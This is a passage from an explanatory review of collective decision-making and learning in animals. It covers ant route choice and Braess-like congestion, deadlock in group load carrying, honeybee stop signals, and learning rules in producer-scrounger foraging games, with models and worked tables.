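This matches the game's prediction for the colony as a whole, but individual leaders fit the game less well. Das Bairagya and colleagues followed the route choices of 46 leaders without the link and 61 with it. If the all-narrow route is an equilibrium of the two-ant game, no leader should ever use another. But leaders changed routes between trips and sometimes returned by a different route from the one they had taken out. They also didn't seem to copy each other. Among 45 ants that had followed a leader before becoming leaders,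 the path they had followed had no detectable effect on the paths they chose later. The researchers therefore turned to a model without strategic interaction.

### Leaders who ignore each other

In the new model, a leader first explores by walking at random, with equal chances of stepping forwards and backwards. An ant who has taken one step along a path of l steps has a chance of 1/l of reaching the far end before she is back at the start. Short paths are therefore easier to complete. With segments of 20 and 48 steps, the odds are 48 to 20 in favour of the narrow one, or about 71 per cent. With the link in place, the explorer faces the same odds in each half of the network, and multiplying them gives the share of trips on each route:

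| Route | Length | Two-ant equilibrium with link | Exploration model with link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, narrow | 40 cm | 100% | 50% |
| Narrow, wide | 68 cm | 0% | 21% |
| Wide, narrow | 68 cm | 0% | 21% |
| Wide, wide | 96 cm | 0% | 9% |

Without the link, both routes are 68 cm long and the explorer uses each half the time. The mixed Nash equilibrium predicts the same split, so we cannot use average route choices on that network to distinguish strategic ants from wandering ones.

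Once a leader has found a route, she repeats it on her next trip with probability p and otherwise explores again. She is as likely to repeat a slow route as a fast one, so p affects only how consistent each leader is, not the average shares in the table. The researchers used the variation between leaders to estimate p as 0.69 (95 per cent interval 0.64 to 0.75). A leader on the all-narrow route would therefore use it again on her next trip about 84 per cent of the time, either by repeating it or by finding it again while exploring.

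This ant is even simpler than a one-sample learner, which compares the results of its trials. The ant has no payoffs and ignores other ants, yet it still crowds the narrow segments. The same happens if the 40 drivers behave like this ant. If each driver chooses between the two routes at random, the average journey takes 65.5 minutes. If the link is open and each driver takes each narrow road with a probability of 71 per cent, the average is 66.7 minutes. This loss of 1.2 minutes is far smaller than the 15 minutes that rational drivers lose, but it requires neither selfishness nor equilibrium. A colony that slows down when it gains a shortcut is therefore poor evidence that its members are playing a game.

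The random walk is better understood as a way of generating route probabilities, since it can hardly describe how the ants literally move. A true random walker would need nearly 4,000 steps on average to cross the linked network, whose shortest route is 40 steps long, and leaders with a follower behind them do not wander like that. The route probabilities depend on how often explorers turn back. An ant who never turned back would choose each segment half the time and use the all-narrow route on only a quarter of her trips. In the moves with the link, the camera covered only the link, so the videos do not show how the leaders explored the segments.

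### The same species on wide bridges

An earlier study provides an independent check on the estimate of p. In *Path minimization in a tandem running Indian ant* (2019), Mukhopadhyay, Pathak and Annagiri tested whether *D. indicum* finds short routes when there is plenty of room, using wooden bridges 5 cm wide. When nine colonies had two bridges of equal length, they used both, and about 45 per cent of leaders kept to a single one. Leaders in those colonies made roughly five runs each. A model leader with p at 0.69 would stay on one bridge for five runs about half the time, which agrees quite well with the observed figure.

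The model does less well when the bridges differ in length. When ten colonies could choose between a 60 cm bridge and a 120 cm one, an average of 88 per cent of tandem runs took the shorter. Random exploration would give 67 per cent. The ants had also explored the long bridge less before the move began, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that something the ants saw or touched may have put them off. In a third experiment, 77 leaders crossed a bridge with two successive forks, each with a short and a long branch. They made 56 per cent of their runs on the shortest of the four routes and 4 per cent on the longest. The two intermediate routes were equally long, so the model predicts equal use, but the ants made 28 per cent of their runs on one and 12 per cent on the other. A tendency to turn right could explain that difference.

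The 88 per cent figure is harder to dismiss. If leaders on uncrowded bridges prefer the short path more strongly than random exploration predicts, they must be using other information, such as landmarks, a running record of distance and direction, or the duration of earlier trips. If they use duration, congestion should weaken their preference for a short but narrow path. In that case, the leaders in the 2026 study may have been responding to traffic after all, but not enough to prevent the delay.

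Das Bairagya and colleagues suggest that the paradox may be an evolutionary spandrel, a by-product that selection never directly favoured. *Diacamma* ants normally move over ground wide enough for several to walk side by side, where the shortest path is also the quickest. Finding short paths would slow the colony only on an artificial network with narrow segments. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure selection.

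### Garden ants push each other onto another path

Black garden ants cope better with crowding. In *Optimal Traffic Organisation in Ants under Crowded Conditions* (2004), Dussutour, Fourcassié and colleagues connected colonies of 500 workers to sugar solution by a bridge that split into two equally long branches. They ran 12 trials at each of four branch widths. When the branches were 10 mm wide, most ants usually ended up on the same one, because they lay scent as they walk and prefer the stronger trail. When the branches were 6 mm wide or less, the ants were regularly using both by the end of most trials. The total traffic was about the same at every width.

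The cause was collisions at the forks. An ant that had just entered a narrow branch and ran into another coming out was pushed onto the other branch about 57 per cent of the time. She then carried on and laid scent there. In the mathematical model that Dussutour and colleagues built, the ants divide equally between the branches once

aγφ/w > 1/3 (approximately),

where φ is the number of ants per minute in each direction, w the width of a branch, γ the probability that a collision redirects an ant, and a a constant for how much room and time a collision takes up. With their values, the switch comes at about 18 ants a minute on a 3 mm branch and 58 on a 10 mm one. No ant has to compare the two branches or know how crowded they are.

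An ant loses nothing by switching between equal branches, but *Diacamma* leaders had to walk farther to avoid the crowd. *Collective decisions in ants when foraging under crowded conditions* describes a more similar choice, in which garden ants chose between branches that differed in both length and width. Heavy traffic always ended up on the wider branch, even if it was longer.

Redirection can also go too far. In *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions*, Peters, Johansson and colleagues (2008) simulated branches of unequal length and found that a higher γ sent more ants down the longer branch. With branches of 10 and 20 cm and 15 ants a minute, the observed value of 0.57 gave the shortest round trip. In other layouts, values between 0.5 and 0.8 did better, so the ants' value is a reasonable compromise but not the best for every layout.

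One possible reason collisions don't help *Diacamma* in the same way is that returning leaders turned back after them in the head-on experiment. When Dussutour and colleagues made their simulated ants turn back instead of switching branches, the ants no longer used both branches, and narrow bridges carried less traffic. Traffic is also much lighter in a *Diacamma* move. The colonies with two equal bridges made fewer than two tandem runs a minute, so a leader meets few ants from whom she could learn that a path is crowded. A garden ant that changes branch also leaves scent that draws others after her, whereas a *Diacamma* leader who finds a clear path benefits only herself and her followers.

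The two species also differ in colony size, habitat and task, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A simpler test would use *Diacamma* alone and widen the narrow segments of the linked network to 5 cm without changing their length. The share of trips on each route should stay the same if leaders ignore each other, but leaders should use the shortcut more often once it is free of congestion if delays influence them.

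## Deadlock in groups: shared loads and nest choice

*Diacamma* leaders can choose their paths independently, but ants carrying a large piece of food together cannot, because it moves only if enough of them pull the same way. In some species the carriers bring their load home quickly, while in others they pull against each other for minutes or even hours. Every ant benefits if the food reaches the nest, so the difficulty is agreeing on a direction.

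### Three rules for giving up

McCreery, Correll and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus or Deadlock?*, asked how little an ant needs to know for her group to escape a deadlock. Their model has 20 identical ants with no memory. At any moment each ant is pulling left, pulling right or taking no part. Idle ants join the two sides at fixed rates, which are equal if neither direction is better. An ant that is already pulling may give up, and McCreery and colleagues compared three rules for how readily she does so. In the table, L and R are the numbers of ants pulling left and right, D is the size of the larger side's lead, and the other letters are constants:

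| Rule | What the ant can sense | Rate at which a left-puller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing | a |
| Oblivious | How well the load is moving | g₂/(g₁ + D) |
| Informed | How well the load is moving, and whether she is pulling with the majority | b₁/(1 + e^(b₂(L − R))) |

An oblivious ant gives up less readily when one side is clearly winning, even if she is on the losing side. An informed ant gives up less readily when she is with the majority and more readily when she is against it.

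When neither direction is better, uninformed and oblivious groups stay deadlocked. If one side gets ahead by chance, ants on both sides still give up at the same rate. The larger side therefore loses more ants, while both sides gain equally from the idle ants, and the lead disappears. McCreery and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each rule, with random variation. Every informed group converged on one direction, but no uninformed or oblivious group did.

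In an informed group, the larger side still has more ants who might give up, but each of them is less likely to do so. The lead grows if the second effect outweighs the first, which happens when

b₂n > 1,

where n is the number of ants pulling each way in a deadlock and b₂ measures how sharply an ant responds to a lead. Suppose b₂ is 0.5, b₁ is 1 and both joining rates are 0.3. If one side leads by a single ant, its members give up at a rate of 0.38 and their opponents at 0.62. In a deadlocked group of 20, about 5.5 ants pull each way and the rest are idle. The product b₂n is then 2.7, so even a tiny lead grows until nearly all 20 ants pull together. In a group of six with the same constants, n is only 1.6 and the product is 0.8, so the deadlock persists. Ants in small groups need to be more sensitive to escape.

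Knowing the way home helps, but the rule that breaks deadlocks can still keep a group going in the wrong direction. Suppose the right-hand direction is better, so idle ants join the right side at a rate of 0.7 and the left at 0.3. In an uninformed or oblivious group, 30 per cent of the pulling ants still pull left. An informed group that starts with every ant idle soon agrees on the right. But if all 20 informed ants start out pulling left, they carry on, because hardly any of them gives up and can rejoin on the other side.

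McCreery and colleagues did not test their rules on real ants. They suggest that the informed rule could explain why some species carry so much better than others, since workers of most species presumably know which way the nest is.

### Crazy ants and the cost of agreement

Longhorn crazy ants, *Paratrechina longicornis*, are among the species that carry loads well in groups. In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015) filmed five colonies in Israel carrying ring-shaped loads. The load's median speed rose linearly with the number of carriers, up to 15, so the ants can't have wasted much effort pulling against each other.

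Most carriers knew little about which way the nest was. An ant that had just taken hold steered the load towards the nest for 5 to 20 seconds and then lost her influence, probably because the load got in the way of her antennae. On average, only about one ant was steering at any time. When the researchers moved a load and its carriers to a clean board with no other ants nearby, the group kept the load moving but wandered.

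Gelblum and colleagues explain this with a model in which carriers who don't know the way either pull or lift. A carrier tends to pull if she is at the front of the moving load and to lift if she is at the back. She uses roughly the same information as McCreery's informed ant, but she changes her task instead of letting go. The researchers inferred this rule by fitting the model to the load's movements, not by observing it directly, and other rules might fit as well.

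Group size matters in this model for much the same reason as in McCreery's. Small groups agree poorly, and two to four crazy ants carried a small load more slowly than a single ant did. In large groups, the model predicts that so many ants agree with each other that a newcomer who knows the way has too little influence. Gelblum and colleagues put a U-shaped block in the ants' path, with a slit that let single ants through but not the load, so the carriers had to back up 5 cm to get round it. Groups carrying a ring of 1 cm radius managed this, but groups of more than 100 ants carrying a ring of 4 cm radius did not. This result fits the model, though the comparison rests on only 11 trials.

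*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* reports a later experiment in which a robot replaced the newcomer. The robot needed the force of two or three ants to make a group reverse a load that turned on a hinge. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*, by contrast, describes groups that agree on a direction without relying on a newcomer or any other leader.

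The same laboratory also compared crazy ants with people. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues had both species move a T-shaped load through a maze scaled to their size. According to Green Matters' *Scientists compared humans and ants maneuvering a T-shaped object through a maze*, the ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. The people pulled on handles, and in some trials they wore masks and sunglasses that restricted their communication.

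Ants did better in groups than alone, but people did not. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of people who could communicate did about as well as their average member. Still, Ofer Feinerman, who worked on both studies, told Nautilus in *The collective power of ants* that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does.

The researchers attribute that gain to a "collective memory", in which a large group keeps going in one direction and so avoids repeating its mistakes. No individual ant needs to remember anything, because the other carriers' pulling keeps her going. This persistence seems to have helped in the maze but left the largest groups stuck behind the U-shaped block, so its usefulness depends on the obstacle.

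### How honeybee scouts stop each other

Honeybees face a similar problem when they choose a new home. In spring, several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and gather nearby. A few hundred scouts look for cavities and advertise those they find with waggle dances, which direct other scouts to the sites. If the scouts remain evenly divided between sites, the swarm may never take off, or it may break up in flight.

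In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley et al. (2011) studied a signal that helps prevent deadlock. A scout gives this stop signal by butting a dancer with her head and buzzing briefly. A single signal rarely has an immediate effect, but a dancer who receives several usually stops dancing. The researchers took two swarms to an island with no natural nest sites, offered each swarm two identical boxes, and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow.

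While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. In two more swarms that had only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but the difference is large and fits the idea that scouts mainly inhibit dances for rival sites, which biologists call cross-inhibition.

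Seeley et al. then used models to test whether the target of the stop signal matters. In these models, a swarm with two equal sites ends up in a stable deadlock if scouts convert opponents directly to their own site or give stop signals to every dancer they meet. If scouts target dancers for the other site and signal often enough, the swarm settles on one site at random. The form of inhibition may also matter for foraging. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compares direct switching with several kinds of stop signal and finds that the choice strongly affects how a colony adapts to changes in its food supply.

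### Breaking a tie, or waiting

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out when the signals break a tie. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two sites of equal value v, and let U be the share committed to neither. Without random variation, their equations are:

dA/dt = vU + vUA − A/v − σAB

dB/dt = vU + vUB − B/v − σAB

In each equation, the first term represents uncommitted scouts that find the site on their own, and the second represents those that dancers recruit. The third represents scouts that lose interest, which happens faster at poor sites. The last represents scouts that become uncommitted because of stop signals from scouts committed to the other site, and σ is the strength of this effect.

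Both sides lose the same number of scouts to stop signals, σAB, so it is not obvious how the signals could favour the larger one. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(vU − 1/v).

A lead therefore grows when U is greater than 1/v². Stop signals help by increasing the number of uncommitted scouts. The side with more dancers then recruits more of them, and its lead grows if it gains more by recruitment than it loses through scouts giving up. The table shows four cases:

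| Value of each site (v) | Stop-signal strength (σ) | Uncommitted scouts in a tie | Share needed for a lead to grow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4% | 11% | Tie, with 48% at each site |
| 3 | 4 | 19% | 11% | 78% at one site, 11% at the other |
| 1.5 | 4 | 33% | 44% | Tie, with 33% at each site |
| 1.5 | 12 | 50% | 44% | 42% at one site, 13% at the other |

With no stop signals, nearly all the scouts commit themselves to one of the two good sites, and too few are left for either side to recruit. With σ at 4, the swarm chooses between the good sites but remains divided between the poor ones. In general, a tie breaks when

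σ > 4v³/(v² − 1)²,

which is 1.7 for the good sites and 8.6 for the poor ones. (The introduction to the paper describes stronger inhibition as raising the value that sites need for a tie to break, but this formula shows that it lowers it.)

The tie between poor sites may be useful, because a third of the scouts are still uncommitted and can go on searching. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, the swarm later discovered a third, better site and chose it. But a swarm can't wait for ever, because it lives on honey carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could gradually increase their signalling, which would move the swarm from the third row of the table to the fourth. Even then only 42 per cent of scouts favour the winning site, so the swarm can decide only if that share is enough. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues,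 2017) also describes this increase as something bees could do, but the experiment with identical boxes did not test it.

When the sites differ in quality, too much inhibition can lead a swarm to settle on the worse one. If the sites are worth 3.2 and 2.8 and σ is 4, the model swarm settles on the better site from any starting point, with about 85 per cent of scouts in favour. If σ is 8, there is a second stable outcome, in which about 73 per cent favour the worse site and 10 per cent the better one. A swarm whose scouts happened to find the worse site first could then remain committed to it.

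The equations also fail if there are more than two equal sites. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) shows that a swarm following these equations can never break a tie among three. Supporters of the third site send more of their stop signals to the larger of the other two groups, because they meet its members more often, which wipes out that group's lead. Reina and colleagues solve the problem by letting scouts spend more time signalling and less searching alone, and by making supporters of better sites signal more. The swarm can still handle only a limited number of equal sites, because breaking a tie takes more signalling as sites are added.

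### Is a team playing a game?

Economists call a group a team if its members all have the same payoff, though they may know different things. Reina and colleagues similarly distinguish groups with conflicts of interest from groups whose interests align. For aligned groups, we can simply ask which procedure works best. Ant carriers seem to be an aligned group. One of the researchers behind the maze experiment told SciTechDaily that the ants in a nest are sisters with common interests.

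The scouts' behaviour after a decision also suggests that they are a team. Once enough scouts had gathered at one of the boxes, the dancers in Seeley's swarms received 210 stop signals from scouts for their own box and 185 from scouts for the other. Scouts competing to promote a favourite site would have little reason to stop dances for it. The change in signalling makes sense if the aim is to end all recruitment and get every scout back to the swarm before it leaves.

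In a team, the best joint outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, because no member can gain by leaving it. A worse outcome can also be an equilibrium, as when two ants both pull their food towards the more distant nest entrance.

Whether a deadlock is an equilibrium depends on the load. Suppose 10 ants are pulling each way and one changes sides, leaving 11 against 9. If a lead of two is enough to move the load, everyone gains, so the deadlock was not an equilibrium. If the load needs a lead of six, no single ant can improve the outcome by switching, and the deadlock is an equilibrium, although not a strict one. McCreery's uninformed ants would stay stuck in both cases. Equilibrium analysis shows that a team can get stuck in a poor outcome, but we need the local rule to work out which groups will do so and from what starting point.

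A game model would be more useful if it predicted something that the local rules do not, such as slacking. If pulling tires the individual ant while the whole colony shares the food, her interests differ from the colony's, and she may do better to ease off as others join in. The force per ant should then fall as the group grows. The crazy ants show no sign of this, since the speed of their loads rose linearly up to 15 carriers. The evidence is less clear for the desert ant *Novomessor cockerelli*. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, note that groups of ants are often slower than lone carriers. They tested whether this is because ants surrounding a load have to pull from awkward positions, but their experiments with one to four ants did not support that explanation. Slacking could explain the slower groups, but so could poor coordination.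 To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure how hard each ant pulls when all her companions are already pulling the same way.

Another test would be whether an ant's behaviour depends on what happened when she pulled with or against the majority on earlier loads. It should if she samples actions and keeps the best. The ants in McCreery's model have no memory, so two groups with the same numbers on each side should behave alike, whatever their members' past experience. A robot like the one that steered the crazy ants could give an ant this experience by repeatedly moving a load in the direction she was pulling, against the efforts of the rest. If that ant, marked for identification, later held out against the majority for longer than her nestmates did, learning from her own results would explain it, but the informed rule would not.

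## Learning rules in foraging games

An ant that learned from her own pulls would need a rule for turning past results into her next choice. Biologists have proposed formulas for such learning rules since about 1980, mostly for foraging fish and birds. In these rules, an animal keeps a value for each option, updates it as payoffs of food arrive, and chooses according to the values. Unlike a one-sample learner, the animal never stops learning, and even old payoffs can still affect the values.

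### Harley's relative payoff sum

In 1981 Calvin Harley asked what kind of learning natural selection should favour in animals that play games with each other. He argued that a learning rule that resists invasion by other rules should bring a population to the ESS of the game it is playing. Animals could then reach the ESS within one lifetime, whereas selection on fixed strategies would take generations.

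Harley's candidate was the relative payoff sum. Afshar (2015), in *Decision Making by Learning Rules in a Frequency Dependent Task*, gives its formula as

T_i(t) = x T_i(t − 1) + (1 − x) r_i + P_i(t).

T_i(t) is the value of option i after round t, and P_i(t) is the payoff from that option in round t, which is zero if the animal chose another option. The animal then chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the total value of all options.

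The memory factor x, between 0 and 1, determines how fast old payoffs lose weight. When x is 0.8, a payoff loses half its weight in about three rounds, and when x is 0.99, this takes 69 rounds. The residual r_i is an inborn value to which T_i returns if the option yields nothing. It stops T_i from falling to zero, so the animal still tries every option occasionally and can notice if a poor one improves.

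Suppose a bird chooses between a left and a right feeder, with x at 0.8 and both residuals at 1:

| Round | Choice and payoff | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of choosing left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Left, 2 seeds | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | Left, nothing | 2.6 | 1 | 72% |
| 3 | Right, 4 seeds | 2.28 | 5 | 31% |
| 4 | Right, nothing | 2.02 | 4.2 | 33% |

Under this learning rule, finding a feeder empty lowers the value a bird assigns to it no more than staying away does. The bird needs to remember only one number per feeder. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) describes traces of the rule in organisms from bacteria to humans.

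### Why matching can miss the equilibrium

Over many rounds, this bird visits each feeder in proportion to the food it has obtained there. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein described this pattern, called matching, in 1961. In a game where each option yields less as more animals choose it, matching can lead to the ESS. If a bird gets a fifth of its food from one of two options and uses that option a fifth of the time, both options yield the same amount of food per use, as they must at a mixed ESS.

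Houston and Sumida (1987), in *Learning rules, matching and frequency dependence*, continued a dispute with Harley over whether matching is really optimal. They compared his rule with others, including the linear operator:

V_i(t) = V_i(t − 1) + a[P_i(t) − V_i(t − 1)].

In the version Afshar uses, the animal applies this formula only to the option it has just tried. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest payoff. If a is 0.2, both values start at 1 and the four payoffs are the same as in the table, a bird that chooses in proportion to its values has a 43 per cent chance of picking left next, instead of 33 per cent.

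The relative payoff sum adds up the payoffs from each option, so it favours options the animal uses often, whereas the linear operator estimates each option's average payoff per use. Matching is therefore much less reliable with the linear operator, because average payoffs are equal at a mixed ESS and an animal that matches its choices to them would use two options equally often.

Take a large flock in which birds can search for food or join others that have found some. Searching earns 6 seeds a minute, and joining earns 10 − 20s, where s is the share of birds that join. The payoffs are equal when 20 per cent join. If memories are long enough for luck to average out, the three versions of learning lead to different results:

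| Rule | Share of birds that join |
|---|---|
| Relative payoff sum, negligible residuals | 20% |
| Relative payoff sum, x = 0.99, residuals of 50 seeds | 26% |
| Linear operator, matching average payoffs | 34% |

In the last case, searching yields nearly twice as much as joining, but the birds never correct the difference. Residuals cause a milder version of the same problem by pulling behaviour towards equal use of the options. They also prevent an animal from settling completely on one option when the ESS is pure. A linear-operator learner that usually chose the option with the higher value would come much closer to 20 per cent, so how an animal uses its estimates matters as much as how it forms them.

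The third rule in the dispute, perfect memory, gives all past payoffs equal weight. The animal's estimate for an option is (α + total payoff)/(β + number of uses), where α and β are constants representing its initial expectation. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* uses a rule of this form, with β set to 1, for simulated animals that mostly choose the better option but occasionally sample the other. Each new payoff changes the estimate less as the animal gains experience, which is a disadvantage if conditions change.

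### Sticklebacks and starlings

Fish sharing two food patches play a simple foraging game. In the ideal free distribution, which *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution* describes as a Nash equilibrium, animals move until none can get more food by going elsewhere. If one patch supplies twice as much food as the other, six equally competitive fish should split four to two.

Manfred Milinski tested Harley's rule on sticklebacks in 1984 and found their behaviour consistent with it. In simulations published the same year, Regelmann showed that the rule also brings unequal competitors very close to the expected distribution. But Afshar points out that the linear operator, which Milinski did not consider, could explain the stickleback results too. The two rules make similar predictions. In the two-to-one example, even a linear operator that matches average payoffs would put 59 per cent of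 the fish at the better patch, or about 3.5 out of six instead of four.

Sudden changes reveal more about how animals learn than steady distributions do. In 1985 Kacelnik and Krebs compared several rules with the behaviour of sticklebacks, goldfish and starlings, and found that the relative payoff sum and one version of the linear operator did poorly when patches ran out quickly. Two years later, Kacelnik, Krebs and Ens gave three starlings a choice of two feeders, then cut off the food at the better one. Of the rules they compared, only a "dual-process" rule predicted the birds' switch well. This rule combines a value for each feeder with a second quantity that falls the longer the feeder goes without providing food.

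Afshar relates this result to the well-known finding in animal learning that animals give up sooner on a source that used to provide food regularly than on one that used to provide it unpredictably. If a feeder has always delivered food on every tenth peck, an eleventh peck without food already suggests that something has changed, whereas it means very little at a feeder that delivers food at random with the same average. A rule that stores only an average cannot distinguish the two feeders. The starlings were not playing a game, but any rule proposed for games should be able to handle such a simple change.

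In simulations of foraging bees, Thuijsman and colleagues (1995) compared the linear operator with two simpler rules, one of which has a bee leave an option after a certain number of failures. Afshar reports that matching was optimal for bees foraging in groups, which reached the ideal free distribution, but not for bees foraging alone.

### Finches that search and finches that join

Most experiments on learning in foraging games have used the producer-scrounger game, in which "producers" search for food and "scroungers" join producers that have found some. Suppose a flock of G birds feeds on patches of F seeds. The finder eats f seeds before anyone arrives, then shares the rest equally with all the scroungers. The two tactics pay equally when the proportion of producers is

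f/F + 1/G.

If five birds feed on patches of ten seeds, and the finder of a patch gets three seeds before the others arrive, half the birds should search. The proportion that should search increases with the finder's share and decreases with flock size.

Mottley and Giraldeau (2000), in *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, tested three captive flocks of spice finches in an apparatus where a bird could either search for food or scrounge, but not both at once. A scrounger's feeding rate fell steadily as scrounging became more common, while a producer's fell slightly or not at all. When the birds could choose, the flocks reached the predicted mixture after five to eight days. This is much too fast for natural selection, but the birds might have inherited a rule such as "scrounge more when food is easy to steal" and needed time to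 assess the conditions.

Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau (2010), in *Learning behaviorally stable solutions to producer–scrounger games*, tested for such a rule by training some flocks of the same species in conditions that favoured a lot of scrounging and others in conditions that favoured little. All the flocks then faced the same two test phases, in which the equilibrium level of scrounging should first have fallen and then risen. Birds from the high-scrounging background still scrounged more than the others, which a fixed response to current conditions cannot explain on its own. Scroungers also became more efficient during the tests. The experiment is good evidence that experience matters, but any rule with a long enough memory could produce the same lasting difference.

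Afshar, Hall and Giraldeau (2015) tested a more specific prediction with zebra finches. In Afshar's earlier simulations, simulated birds that used the linear operator reproduced nearly all the published results on the effects of group size, patch richness and other conditions. They also scrounged more when patches varied in richness. Under the simple model above, this variation should make no difference if the average number of seeds stays the same and the finder always eats the same number first. A likely reason is that searching brings less predictable payoffs. After a few poor finds, a learner searches less and so takes longer to discover that its estimate is too low.

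The experiment used 20 males in four flocks of five, feeding from a board with 100 wells. In each trial, six wells contained 60 seeds in total, either ten in each or two wells each with five, ten and fifteen. Every flock experienced both treatments for six days each, with five trials a day, and the first day served as training. The researchers followed one bird for two minutes in each trial and counted how many of its patches it found by joining others. Their fitted statistical model implies the following levels for a typical bird:

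| Patches | First recorded day | Fifth recorded day |
|---|---|---|
| All with 10 seeds | 67% by joining | 50% by joining |
| With 5, 10 or 15 seeds | 42% by joining | 70% by joining |

The final difference and the gradual divergence both fit the prediction, but the difference on the first recorded day is in the opposite direction. Each treatment came first for two of the flocks, so some birds may have carried over habits from the previous treatment, which would produce such a difference.

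The study did not test the linear operator against other learning rules. Its result is evidence against the idea that birds respond only to long-run averages but, as Afshar and colleagues acknowledge, birds that preferred more predictable food would also have scrounged more. Individual differences were much larger than the effect of the treatment. Birds that scrounged the most with uniform patches usually did so with variable ones too (correlation 0.83).

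Wild birds are at least as consistent in their foraging roles. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, found that great tits in five subpopulations divided into producers and scroungers over four weeks, and that individuals kept to their roles over three years. Slower learners were more likely to scrounge, and larger subpopulations had proportionally more scroungers, in line with the formula.

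Learning could create such specialists. In a small group, if one bird happens to search successfully, joining becomes more profitable for the others. They then search less, which leaves more food for the first bird to find. *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* explores how frequency-dependent rewards can divide initially identical learners in this way. Physical differences may also contribute. *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game* models two types of coho salmon that differ in their ability to steal food and in how easily others steal from them, and calculates a separate equilibrium for each type.

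In a newer study, *Among-trait covariance and cross-year repeatability for direct and indirect individual effects*, de Groot, Wijnhorst and colleagues tested how much partners affect a bird's foraging. They caught 245 wild house sparrows in Norway over two winters and put them in groups of six. On each of two days, they tested all 20 possible trios from a group for 15 minutes each. Sparrows that searched more caused their partners to scrounge more, as the game predicts, but the effect was small. The identities of both partners together explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in searching and 5.8 per cent in scrounging, compared with 21 and 15 per cent for the bird's own identity. Measurement error makes all these figures somewhat uncertain. The small effect does not rule out learning, because we would not expect a bird with a long memory to adjust much to partners that changed after every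 trial.

### The behavioural gambit

If learning always led to the ESS, biologists could predict behaviour without knowing how animals learn. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) question the assumption that it does, which they call the behavioural gambit. It builds on the phenotypic gambit, the older assumption that genetics does not prevent the best behaviour from evolving. The behavioural gambit adds the assumption that psychological mechanisms such as learning do not prevent flexible animals from performing that behaviour.

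There is some mathematical support for the gambit. Barfuss (2021) explains in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* that Börgers and Sarin proved that one of the simplest reinforcement rules can converge to the replicator dynamics. The probabilities with which one learner chooses its actions then change in the same way as the shares of different types in an evolving population. But other learning rules may not converge to these dynamics. An animal may also use one learning mechanism for foraging, choosing mates and building nests, in which case selection would favour a compromise that is not ideal for any of them.

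Simulations comparing learning rules have produced different winners. In Beauchamp's simulations (2000), the linear operator consistently earned more than the relative payoff sum and perfect memory, but Beauchamp had chosen each rule's settings arbitrarily. In *Finding the evolutionarily stable learning rule for frequency-dependent foraging* (2009), Hamblin and Giraldeau let the settings evolve before running a tournament in a producer-scrounger game, and the relative payoff sum won. According to Afshar, though, its best settings produced animals whose behaviour hardly changed, and neither study included animals that did not learn.

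Afshar added these missing competitors. In populations of up to 90 simulated foragers, some always searched or always joined, some mixed the two in inherited proportions, and some learned using the linear operator. In a stable environment, every type of population reached a similar overall level of joining, as the behavioural gambit assumes. When the types competed over 500 generations, foragers that always used the same tactic came to dominate. Learners did better when conditions changed, but they never took over completely. The gambit may therefore be reasonable for predicting a group's average behaviour in stable conditions, but not for predicting what each individual does or how a group responds to change.

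### Learners that do better with a bias

Animals that learn can reach a Nash equilibrium and still be open to exploitation. Suppose five animals repeatedly choose between two equally good patches, and each animal's payoff falls linearly with the number of others at its patch. If all five learn, each will use both patches half the time and meet two others on average. If one animal instead always goes to the left patch, the other four learn to go there only a third of the time. They still meet two others on average at either patch, but the animal that never switches meets only 1.33 and so gets a higher payoff.

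*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* uses models of a symmetric game to show why selection may not preserve unbiased learning. In these models, selection first drives a population towards having no bias, but once the population is unbiased, individuals with a small bias in either direction do better. The paper predicts that unbiased learning will also be unstable in the producer-scrounger game.

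Leimar and McNamara (2019) apply the same logic to cooperation in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, modelling animals that repeatedly invest in a joint project. Each animal varies its investment slightly from round to round and shifts its average towards amounts that bring a higher payoff than it expected. In simulations, their investments approach the Nash equilibrium of a single round of the game.

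With the values in their main example, two able partners who invest a₁ and a₂ each receive 1 + 4m − m², where m is the average investment. Each pays a cost of half the square of her own investment. At the equilibrium both invest 1 and earn 3.5. Now suppose the first partner feels an extra cost of 0.4 per unit invested that does not really exist:

| | First invests | Second invests | First's true payoff | Second's true payoff |
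|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither biased | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Only first biased | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| Both biased | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

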